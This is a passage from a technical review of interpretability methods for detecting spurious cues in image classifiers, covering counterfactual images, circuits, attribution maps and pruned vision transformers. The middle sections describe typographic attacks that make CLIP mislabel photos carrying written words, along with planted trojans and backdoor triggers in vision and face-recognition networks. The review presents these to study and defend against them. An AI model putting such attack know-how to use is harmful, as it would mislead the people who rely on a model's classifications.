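Cues in medical images are often harder to name than a ruler. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin classifiers, including two smartphone apps. They trained generative models to alter a photo until the classifier's output changed, while keeping the photo realistic. The resulting counterfactual image shows how the photo might have looked if the classifier had given the other answer. They did not use circuits, and they considered attribution maps a poor fit because colour, pigment and texture can all occupy the same pixels.

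Two dermatologists examined thousands of these images in pairs, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant, without knowing which was which, and listed the differences they saw. The most common difference for every classifier was darker pigment in the mark, which doctors also use as a sign of melanoma. Others were doubtful signs, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photo.

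How often a difference appears on such a list depends partly on what the generative model tends to change and what a dermatologist can notice. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also notes that a generated image may reflect what the generator has learned about realistic pictures rather than the classifier's decision rule, so it proposes a method without a generator. The dermatologists' list is best read as a set of hypotheses. A plain accuracy test had already shown that there were problems to look for, since all five classifiers performed poorly on an outside collection with diverse skin tones and rare diseases.

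DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did test their hypotheses by altering images in an earlier study of chest X-rays, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks the way other researchers had trained published COVID-19 detectors, taking infected patients' X-rays from journal figures and websites and the others from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

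Attribution maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that distinguish left from right, which differed in style between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect, which is much better evidence that the network relied on them than the highlighted pixels are.

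Testing at other hospitals was simpler and exposed the problem first, but it could not identify the cue. Such testing can also miss a fault, because a network can do well at a new hospital by relying on a misleading cue that is also present there. For example, the networks also used the patient's position in the frame, which differed between infected and other patients in both sets of hospitals.

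Another simple check examines the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one cue, such as image sharpness, and tests whether they can separate positive X-rays from negative ones. The sharpness and contrast detectors could do so in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check shows which cues a classifier could exploit, but not which ones it does, and it covers only cues that have a detector.

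### Steering a model away from written words

If someone writes "orange" on a photo of a dog, models in the CLIP family may classify the dog as an orange. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Żukowska and colleagues used Vi-CD to extract circuits for 13 words that worked well as attacks on OpenCLIP. This time they patched between photos with the word and the same photos without it, so the circuits contain connections that carry the effect of the writing.

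Instead of cutting these connections, they steered the components that send information along them. For each component, they averaged the difference between its scaled activations with and without the word, which gives a direction v. During classification they changed each activation h to

h − s × max(c, 0) × v, where c = (h · v) / |v|²

The number c measures how far the activation extends in the direction of the writing. When the strength s is 1, the formula removes that component entirely. If c is negative, the formula leaves the activation unchanged.

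| Style of text | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on clean photos | Accuracy on attacked photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the steering strength at which attack success fell by about 90%, so that fall is less impressive than it looks. The loss of accuracy on clean photos is more informative. It was 1.2 percentage points for steering against large text and more than seven for text around the border. Steering also undid only part of the harm, since the steered model was right on 50.0% of photos with a large word, compared with 57.0% of clean photos before steering.

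Steering random sets of connections of the same size hurt accuracy about as much but reduced the attacks' success only weakly and inconsistently. Steering connections from outside the circuit sometimes made the attacks more successful.

The contrast was smaller in a second experiment, in which captions contained words for weapons and the model had to match harmless photos to the right captions. Steering with weapon circuits cut the rate of wrong matches from 11.7% to about 5%, but steering with random connections, as a control, cut it to about 9%. Around 40% of the improvement therefore did not depend on choosing the weapon circuits.

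A successful intervention of this kind is stronger evidence than a diagram of the circuit, because a plausible diagram can include components that merely happen to be active when there is writing in the photo. If the writing influenced the label through other connections, steering these ones would not stop the attack, or would stop it only by damaging the model in general. The random controls and the clean photos make those alternatives unlikely for the typographic circuits.

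They don't show that the circuit contains every route from the writing to the label. In the skin classifier, 40 pruned neurons were clearly not the only route. Cues can also work in combination, in which case testing them one at a time misses the fault. Dreyer and colleagues found this with an ImageNet classifier that associates oxen with palm trees, carts and Indian people. They generated pictures without an ox. When a picture contained just one of the three cues, its "ox" score was easy to distinguish from a real ox's (AUC above 0.98). With all three together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five guesses for more than half the pictures.

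It is equally hard to rule out that steering harms performance on other tasks. Steering may well make a model worse at tasks in which the writing matters, such as telling a pharmacy from a bakery by its sign, and ImageNet accuracy is weak evidence about those tasks. An obvious alternative is a program that finds writing in a photo and paints over it before classification. Żukowska and colleagues compared their circuits only with other sets of connections, so it remains unclear whether steering is the better defence.

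### When a simpler method is enough

An engineer who knows the cue often doesn't need a circuit. Subgroup testing requires only photos with and without the cue, and retraining the last layer requires only photos in which the cue no longer predicts the class. Neither method identifies the cue used to separate the photos, but a short list of features can do so with little effort.

In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), crowd workers looked at the five features that contributed most to each of 768 ImageNet classes and said whether each feature showed part of the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they placed 468 of the 3,840 features outside the object. The labeling took about 19,200 answers at ten cents each, or roughly $1,900.

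Each of the 468 is still only a suspicion, but the feature can be used to test it. Sorting a class's photos by how strongly they activate the feature puts those with the cue at one end and those without it at the other. If the classifier is much less accurate on the photos without the cue, the suspicion was probably right, and those photos are the ones to use for retraining the last layer.

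## Whether inspection finds a fault nobody has named

The repairs described so far do not show how often inspection works, because an engineer who misses a fault has no finding to publish. To measure this, researchers train some classifiers with a fault and others without it, then see which ones an inspection flags. The detection rate is the share of faulty models flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models flagged. A useful inspection needs a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate, since anyone can detect every fault by flagging every model.

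### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could reveal a fault that an engineer hasn't been told about, such as a knee-arthritis classifier's reliance on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of ten dog breeds, and planted a cue in the training images of one class. The cue was an easily seen text tag or pattern of stripes, or a blurred background, which is hard to see.

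A network may ignore a planted cue, so the study tested whether each model relied on it. The study added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction changed to the class that had carried the cue in training. It called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

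They then tested attribution maps, concept activation and training-point ranking. Concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the user has to define with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

The similarity score used to compare attribution maps is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for hand X-rays as a range across four ways of computing the maps.

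| Maps compared | Score of a good method | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The top row measures detection of a known cue, because the inspector has to choose an image that contains it. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well and the blur hardly at all. The bottom row measures false alarms. Maps for normal models often highlighted the tag too, although these models ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it.

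The middle row represents an inspector who doesn't know the cue and has only ordinary images, and it is harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues treat as weak similarity, so the maps differed. But two normal models trained from different random seeds would also produce somewhat different maps, and nothing in the difference indicates a tag.

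Concept activation detected tags and stripes when the user tested for them, but missed the blur even when the user tested for it. Testing for other concepts, such as the bones a radiologist would look at, revealed none of the planted cues.

Two hundred people also took part in a study of the dog classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other group. Participants then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a model for use. The table gives the median ratings.

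| What people saw | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject the spurious models. Attribution maps and concept activation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale. The median fell below 3 only for people who had both a warning and concept activation. People shown influential training images gave both kinds of model equally middling ratings.

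Explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations. A control group received uninformative explanations and did worse than people who received none.

### Information that people do not see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo and colleagues (2022) objected to the similarity scores and tested them on artificial attribution maps. On the test for a known cue, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect maps scored 1.000, so a map can score high without being useful.

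They replaced the human inspector with a second neural network. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the inspecting network on explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could classify explanations of the remaining 60 models as coming from a spurious or a clean model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

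With attribution maps, the network was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones. It did well on the three-dimensional shapes even when the image contained no cue and belonged to a class unrelated to the cue. People could see no obvious sign of a fault in those maps.

This is compatible with the result of Adebayo and colleagues, because a map can contain information that a person can't see. A planted cue might make thousands of pixels very slightly brighter. A network trained on many maps from both kinds of model can learn this pattern, but a person who has only one model and nothing to compare it with can't.

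Such a network may not find unknown faults in practice, because every spurious model in its training set had the same planted cue as the models it later judged. To build one for a real classifier, an engineer would first have to train dozens of copies with the fault, and so would have to name the fault beforehand. A harder test would be to train the inspecting network on models with several cues and test it on models with a different cue.

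### Newer trials

A trojan is a deliberately planted fault that leaves a model behaving normally until a hidden trigger appears in the image. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover them. They argue that tools which analyse existing images can only reveal features the user already has in a dataset, which puts the 16 attribution tools they tested at a disadvantage to methods that synthesise images from scratch. They also note that interpretability tools have identified comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

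*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) searches for an object that makes a network mistake people for one particular person. The method flags the network if the best object it finds works often enough. Its test set includes 50 attacks with one trigger and 10 with two. The paper notes that the method may also find biases that nobody planted. This complicates the false-alarm rate, because a flag on an untampered network might be wrong about tampering but still reveal a real fault.

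The largest of the newer benchmarks for ordinary cues has 130 models. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built each one from an object detector and a second model that detects an attribute. For example, a bird detector with a planted dependence on beaches gives its full score to a bird on a beach and a lower score to a bird anywhere else.

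The inspector is SAIA, an AI agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA generates and edits images, records the detector's scores and proposes a hypothesis about what raises them. It then generates ten images that should score high if the hypothesis is right and ten that should score low. If the scores do not separate as predicted, it revises the hypothesis and tries again, for up to ten rounds. A full run costs about $3.

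On strongly biased models, a language model acting as judge found SAIA's description closer to the truth than a rival method's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The rivals included an agent called MAIA with the same tools but without the final check, and a method that only describes the highest-scoring images. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two planted preferences each:

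| Planted preference | SAIA found both | SAIA found one | SAIA found neither | MAIA found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score only if both attributes are present | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Full score if either attribute is present | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Cues that can replace each other are hard to find by editing images. One detector prefers benches that are wooden or on a beach, so changing the wood to metal doesn't affect its response to a bench on a beach. SAIA concluded that this detector preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

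The image generator can hide a cue as well. When SAIA prompted it for "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always drew a man, so SAIA had no images of women to compare scores against. SAIA still found that a tie detector was biased toward men, but it needed more rounds when the generator had the same bias.

The benchmark has no sound models, so it gives no false-alarm rate. SAIA is instructed to reveal biases, and if no proposal passes the check, it returns the one that came closest, so it may well name a bias in a sound model too.

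SAIA uses only a model's scores, not its internal components, so its results are a baseline that circuits ought to beat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes agents that could also inspect those components, for example to test whether a model's activations reveal a person's gender and then whether changing those activations alters the model's behaviour. The 130 models are a poor test of such agents because the planted preference comes from a separate model, not from anything the detector learned.

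*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests for both detections and false alarms, but in classifiers of sound rather than images. It planted five cues, of which the models learned four. Its method clearly named three of those and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms on models without a learned cue. These results are encouraging, but there are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

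For circuits and sparse-autoencoder features in image classifiers, neither rate seems to be known. Experiments usually start with a known cue. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects features that are more active on photos with the cue than on photos without it, so somebody has to sort the photos by that cue first. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training photos of dogs, then tests the models on photos of ships with the same patch. This is a good way to study how reliance on a cue grows with its frequency, but it doesn't test whether inspection would find a cue nobody had identified.

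Researchers could use a similar design to compare inspection with ordinary testing. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and adds a cue (a patch, a type of background or a colour tint) that matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. One test set keeps this association and another assigns the cue at random. Comparing a model's accuracy on the two sets would show how much it relies on the cue without using an explanation of the model, but only because the researchers know which cue to randomise.

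Even a known concept can be hard to test for. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as a wrist, from a network's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. A "wrist" probe might instead detect bare skin, so it could flag the wrong cue or miss a wrist under a sleeve.

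### Cues that disappear from a comparison

Some methods miss a cue because of how they are set up, however carefully people use them. Vi-CD, for example, compares each photo with a copy that lacks the object but keeps the background, so it leaves out connections that carry only background.

The input that Vi-CD gives to each component v shows where the background cue goes:

input to v = Σ over connections in the circuit of r(photo) + Σ over the other connections of r(copy)

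Here r is what a connection into v carries. If a connection carries only background, r(photo) equals r(copy), and the sum is the same whether or not the connection is in the circuit.

The background cue still affects the result, because it arrives through the connections outside the circuit. In the watch detector, the copy of a worn watch has no dial or strap but keeps the wrist:

| Circuit | Dial | Strap | Wrist | Margin |
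|---|---|---|---|---|
| {dial} | 1 (photo) | 0 (copy) | 1 (copy) | 1.9 |
| {strap} | 0 (copy) | 1 (photo) | 1 (copy) | 0.4 |

Both circuits give the label "watch". Without the wrist, {dial} would have a margin of 0.4 and {strap} a margin of −1.1. A person who reads {strap} as the whole explanation would conclude that a strap is enough for the label, when it is enough only if the wrist is also present.

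In a real transformer, attention heads mix information from all over the image, so few connections carry only background. Connections that carry background along with other information may stay in the circuit, so the method is much less sensitive to background cues but perhaps not completely insensitive.

An engineer looking for such cues could reverse the comparison by keeping the object and replacing the background. Patching the wrist would then lower the watch detector's margin by 1.5. The experiment should be feasible, because the photos Żukowska and colleagues used come from ForAug, a dataset made by recombining objects and backgrounds. The reversed comparison would reveal a background cue even if nobody had named it, but would miss cues on the object itself, such as a logo.

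Automatic methods of proposing cues also miss some. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and tests each segment as a concept, so the user doesn't need to name any. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

Attribution maps also have a mathematical limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a feature's score can tell a user if the model's output would change when that feature changes. On an X-ray, the feature might be a pixel in a watermark. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

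- Completeness: the scores for an image add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, often a single black image.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. Finally, it assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

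Under these assumptions, any rule that uses only the score has a worst-case detection rate no higher than its worst-case false-alarm rate, so in the worst case it does no better than flipping a coin.

Two models can give a pixel the same score but respond differently when its brightness changes. Suppose an image has a single pixel, with brightness 0.8 in the photo and 0 in the black baseline. Model A always outputs 0. Model B's output equals the brightness up to 0.4, then falls at the same rate, reaching 0 at brightness 0.8. With only one pixel, completeness requires its score to equal the output on the photo minus the output on the baseline, which is 0 for both models. But dimming the pixel to 0.7 leaves A's output at 0 and raises B's to 0.1.

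Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary trained networks on three standard image datasets, since a worst case may not be typical. They checked whether the scores identified the pixels whose changes affected the output most. SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler methods, including plain gradients, did little better than guessing. These experiments may understate how well a person could spot a tag on a map, because they scored individual pixels and a tag covers many.

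The theorem does not rule out every option. All the methods work on linear models, such as the watch detector. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A user can also always change the feature and run the model again. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. However, the user has to choose the ten pixels, so this only tests a suspicion the user already has. The theorem is about scores for input features, and its proof does not directly apply to circuits.

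*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. The result applies to spurious cues, which by definition tend to occur with their class. If nearly every watch in the training photos is on a wrist, the model from one training run may rely more on the dial, and the model from another more on the wrist. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so finding no fault in one is weak evidence that a retrained copy has none.

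### What a clean inspection is worth

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30% of classifiers rely on a serious spurious cue, and that an inspection flags 60% of these faulty classifiers and 20% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 classifiers, 300 are faulty and 700 are sound. The inspection passes 120 of the faulty ones and 560 of the sound ones, so 120 of the 680 that pass are faulty. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 30% to about 18%.

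In general, if d is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, a clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by (1 − d)/(1 − f). With the same starting probability of 30%, other rates give:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 3% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 80% | 0% | 8% |
| 80% | 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |

When the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, as in the worst case of Bilodeau and colleagues, a clean result gives no evidence that the model is sound. The last three rows show that with a detection rate of 80%, a clean result can be quite reassuring or worthless, depending on the false-alarm rate. A trial therefore needs to include sound models, because a benchmark of faulty models cannot measure the false-alarm rate.

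An average detection rate also hides differences between cues. A method might detect 90% of visible tags and almost no background cues, so a clean result would be almost no evidence against a background fault. Repeating the inspection helps only if the second inspection tends to miss different faults. In the first example, a second clean result from an independent inspection with the same rates would lower the probability from 18% to 10%. Running Vi-CD again on new photos would not help with background cues, because the new copies would keep their backgrounds too.

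## Why a small, accurate sub-network can misdescribe the model

A circuit can be small, easy to read and accurate on every test photo but still work differently from the model, so inspecting its components can give a wrong account of the model. The clearest evidence comes from language models that researchers built to be easy to interpret. It is also relevant to image classifiers, because Zhang's masks for vision transformers use the same search method.

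### Weight-sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to follow. Ordinary models, in which nearly every weight is non-zero, are called dense.

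Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask with mean ablation and looked for the smallest circuit with a cross-entropy of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of 86%. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predict code equally well.

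The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Gao and colleagues did more than measure their circuits' accuracy. When they removed a circuit's components and left the rest of the model running, the model did far worse on the task. They also used a circuit to predict a mistake. That circuit determines how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The complete model made the predicted mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence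 for the circuit, because nobody had chosen it to fit those lists.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models have a clear meaning on their own, which is not true of dense models. However, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also warn that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and a later replication showed how misleading it can be.

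### Circuits that the model never used

The replication used similar models trained on simple stories and confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. About ten components were enough for one task, which was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The replication then ran the same search on a nonsense version of the task, in which the right continuation was "when" for women's names and "is" for men's. The search found a circuit of about 30 components that solved this with more than 95% accuracy. It had built a new mechanism from the model's existing components, since the model is very unlikely to have learned a rule that ordinary text doesn't follow.

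Switching components off can give a network a new ability. Suppose the watch detector had two more components, clasp A and clasp B, which respond identically to clasps. Clasp A has a weight of 3 and clasp B a weight of −3, so they always cancel, and a clasp never affects the label. A photo of a necklace shows a clasp but no dial, strap or wrist, and the full model gives it a margin of −1.6. If somebody searches for a circuit that labels necklaces as watches, keeping only clasp A solves this nonsense task perfectly, because the margin is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 when there is a clasp and −1.6 when there isn't.

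Earlier experiments on image classifiers had shown the same thing in an extreme form. Researchers took networks with random, untrained weights and searched for masks that select which parts to keep. With a suitable mask, such a network could do well on vision tasks, and its performance came entirely from the choice of parts. This differs from the better-known lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a random network contains small sub-networks that can learn as well as the whole network when trained.

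A circuit found in a trained network may still reflect a real mechanism, even though the same kind of search can succeed where there is none. The real pronoun task needed only a third as many components as the nonsense task. But small size and high accuracy are weak evidence until someone shows that the same search fails, or needs a much larger circuit, when there is no mechanism to find.

The replication also found mismatches on real tasks. One component acted as a question detector in its circuit, but its activation in the complete model did not distinguish questions from statements. Pruning changes a component's inputs, so it can change what the component responds to. In an image classifier, a feature picture made with the complete network may therefore mislabel the same channel inside a circuit.

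In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, although in the full model it attends mostly to the name. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining channels responded strongly to names and weakly to everything else. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss the step in which the full model finds the name.

Some circuits followed a different rule from the model's. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the shop, Rita urged" with "him" or "her". Every sentence used in the search had one man's name and one woman's name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's gender. Testing on more sentences of this kind could not distinguish the two rules, but testing on sentences with two men or two women could. The full model got 81% of these same-gender sentences right. Of 100 searches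 that differed only in their random choices, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong.

### What to put in place of the removed components

The size of a circuit depends on what replaces everything outside it. In the replication, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, which needed around 100 components for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Mean ablation may have been more faithful, even though the smaller circuits at first seemed like a reason to prefer zero ablation.

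Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, replace each removed component with the constant that minimises the loss. This produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier kinds of ablation. The method has a good rationale, since a constant carries no information about the particular input, and the best constant does the least damage beyond removing that information. However, it also optimises one more part of the circuit for accuracy, and lower loss makes the circuit a better description of the model only if the model itself works the way the circuit does.

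Zero ablation can also make a component look informative when it isn't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was choosing between two possible capitals for a country. Setting them to zero cut the margin of the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect, so the selected neurons passed by the usual standard. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries hardly changed the margin. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so zero ablation had removed a constant that the model needs, and Yavuz found no sign that the neurons held information about any particular capital.

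Comparing with random components therefore isn't enough. An engineer who thinks a channel detects wrists should also patch in its activations from a photo without a wrist, and then from another photo with one. If the engineer is right, only the first patch should change the result much.

One proposed remedy for invented circuits is to vary which components outside the circuit stay on. If those components don't matter, the circuit should work whether they are on or off. So the tester ablates random subsets of them, or runs a second search, called an adversary, for the subset whose ablation does the most damage. In the watch detector, {clasp A} fails whenever clasp B stays on, because the necklace's margin falls back to −1.6. A random subset would expose this about half the time. On a front view of a worn watch, which hides the clasp, {dial} passes with every subset because its margin never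 drops below 0.4.

Researchers who break down the weights of language models into simpler parts adopted this remedy after meeting similar problems. They warn that an unrestricted adversary can exploit random noise to break faithful circuits, so they require theirs to choose one pattern of ablations for a whole batch of inputs.

### A more careful search in vision transformers

Zhang's study is the most careful test of these problems on vision transformers. It examines whether pruning, which deletes weights from a finished model, simplifies the model's decisions as training with sparse weights seems to. To compare circuits from different models fairly, Zhang built an evaluation called IMPACT, designed to keep the circuit search from favouring any one model.

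Zhang deleted 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III using Wanda, a method that removes weights whose size multiplied by their typical input is low. Further training, either on labels or on the original model's outputs, then restored some of the pruned models' accuracy. Because further training alone can change a circuit, Zhang also gave an unpruned copy of the model the same training on labels.

The first safeguard is to train the masks on the model's own decisions rather than on the labels. Zhang tested how far label-trained masks can depart from the model by training them to give images of an unrelated class the target class's label, much like labelling necklaces as watches. Circuits with 19% of the dense model's components did this with 92.9% accuracy on new photos. When the labels were random, accuracy on new photos stayed near 50%. Other label-trained circuits separated their class better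 than the model they came from, as do certified circuits.

Choosing a circuit to match the model's decisions avoids favoring circuits that follow a better rule than the model does, but the chosen circuit could still compute those decisions differently from the model.

The second safeguard concerns LayerNorm, a step in transformers that rescales activations to a standard size by dividing them by their spread. Suppose a hundred components each add 0.1 in the direction of "watch", for a total of 10, and the spread of all the activations is 20. After LayerNorm, the signal for "watch" is 10/20 = 0.5. A circuit that keeps only ten of these components adds 1. But if ablation also reduces the spread to 2, the signal after LayerNorm is again 1/2 = 0.5, and a tenth of the components appears to produce the whole signal.

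When Zhang held LayerNorm to the full model's scale, label-trained circuits of the dense model lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy, and those of a model pruned to 90% lost 11.3. Amplification had therefore flattered the dense model more. Using the exact scale during training was unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to nothing. The final version divides by

max(spread in the full model, spread in the circuit)

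which rules out amplification but still allows LayerNorm to shrink activations that have grown too large. In the example, the divisor stays at 20, and the ten components contribute only 0.05.

In the replication on story models, preventing amplification also led to much larger circuits. Circuits from the larger model got better at sentences with two names of the same gender, but those from the smaller model got worse. Preventing amplification therefore removes one way a circuit can misdescribe the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit follows the model's rule.

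The third safeguard is to compare circuits that match their models equally well, since a circuit can always be smaller if it is allowed to be less faithful. Counting agreements is a poor way to check this when a class is rare. If a model predicts "alligator" on 10% of photos, a circuit that never predicts it agrees with the model 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

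Here p_o is the share of photos on which the circuit and the model agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each predicts the class. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the circuit that never predicts "alligator", p_o and p_e are both 90%, so κ is 0. If the circuit and the model each predict the class on half the photos and agree on 90% of all photos, p_e is 50% and κ is 0.8.

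For each class, Zhang trimmed every model's circuit to the smallest size that reached a common κ, which averaged 0.69. If a circuit and its model each predict the class about half the time, a κ of 0.69 means they disagree on roughly 15% of photos.

Each choice mattered. The table shows what happens to circuits of the model that had 90% of its weights removed and was then trained on the original model's outputs.

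| Change to the search | Result with the change | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Show all photos of the class first, then the others | 6.1 points larger than dense circuits | 1.5 points larger |
| Let LayerNorm amplify | 2.3 points smaller than dense circuits | 0.3 points larger |
| Match raw agreement and not κ | 14.2% of the components | 15.9% of the components |

Points are percentage points of all components. The LayerNorm row has wide margins of error, and neither of its differences is clearly above or below zero. The first row is the most worrying, because few people would think to report the order of the training photos.

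With the safeguards in place, circuits from the dense model averaged 15.0% of the components. Those from the pruned models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 more components per class. Further training without pruning accounted for part of the increase. No other setting that Zhang tried produced a clear reduction.

Pruned models are also more fragile, which may make their circuits larger. When a random 10% of components are replaced by their averages, the dense model keeps 76% of its accuracy, while the models pruned to 90% keep 1% or 2%. Mean ablation might therefore force the search to keep extra components just to keep the network working. Zhang checked this on 20 classes by using activations from other photos instead of averages. The circuits in models pruned to 70% were still larger than those in the dense model, but the circuits in models pruned to 90%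 no longer clearly differed in size from the dense ones.

Pruning did make the weights simpler by one measure. Zhang divided each block's neurons into groups and compared how cleanly the groups separated with how cleanly they would separate if the weights were shuffled. This gap doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 after pruning to 70%, and reached 1.03 at 90%. Circuits also looked 3 or 9 times smaller when counted in weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere, and their share of the remaining weights was no smaller. A supplier's description of a pruned classifier as sparse and modular is therefore not evidence that its decisions are easier to explain.

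This is consistent with the findings of Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse during training. Zhang suggests that such training can organise a computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation already organised. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start.

The circuits still helped locate a class's computation. In a stricter version of the restoration test, Zhang restored deleted weights inside a class's circuit and, separately, an equal number of deleted weights outside it, matched by layer and pruning score. Restoring the weights inside the circuit undid 94% of the damage from pruning, compared with 8% for those outside.

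Zhang also tested restoring weights chosen by how much they seemed likely to help a class in the pruned model. The resulting repair was spurious, because the model then gave that class's label to nearly every photo. Restoring the circuit's weights raised such false predictions by only 0.1 percentage points. So the circuits contain the right parts, but the test is much weaker evidence about how those parts work together, which is what the circuits from the story models misrepresented.

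### Several circuits for one decision

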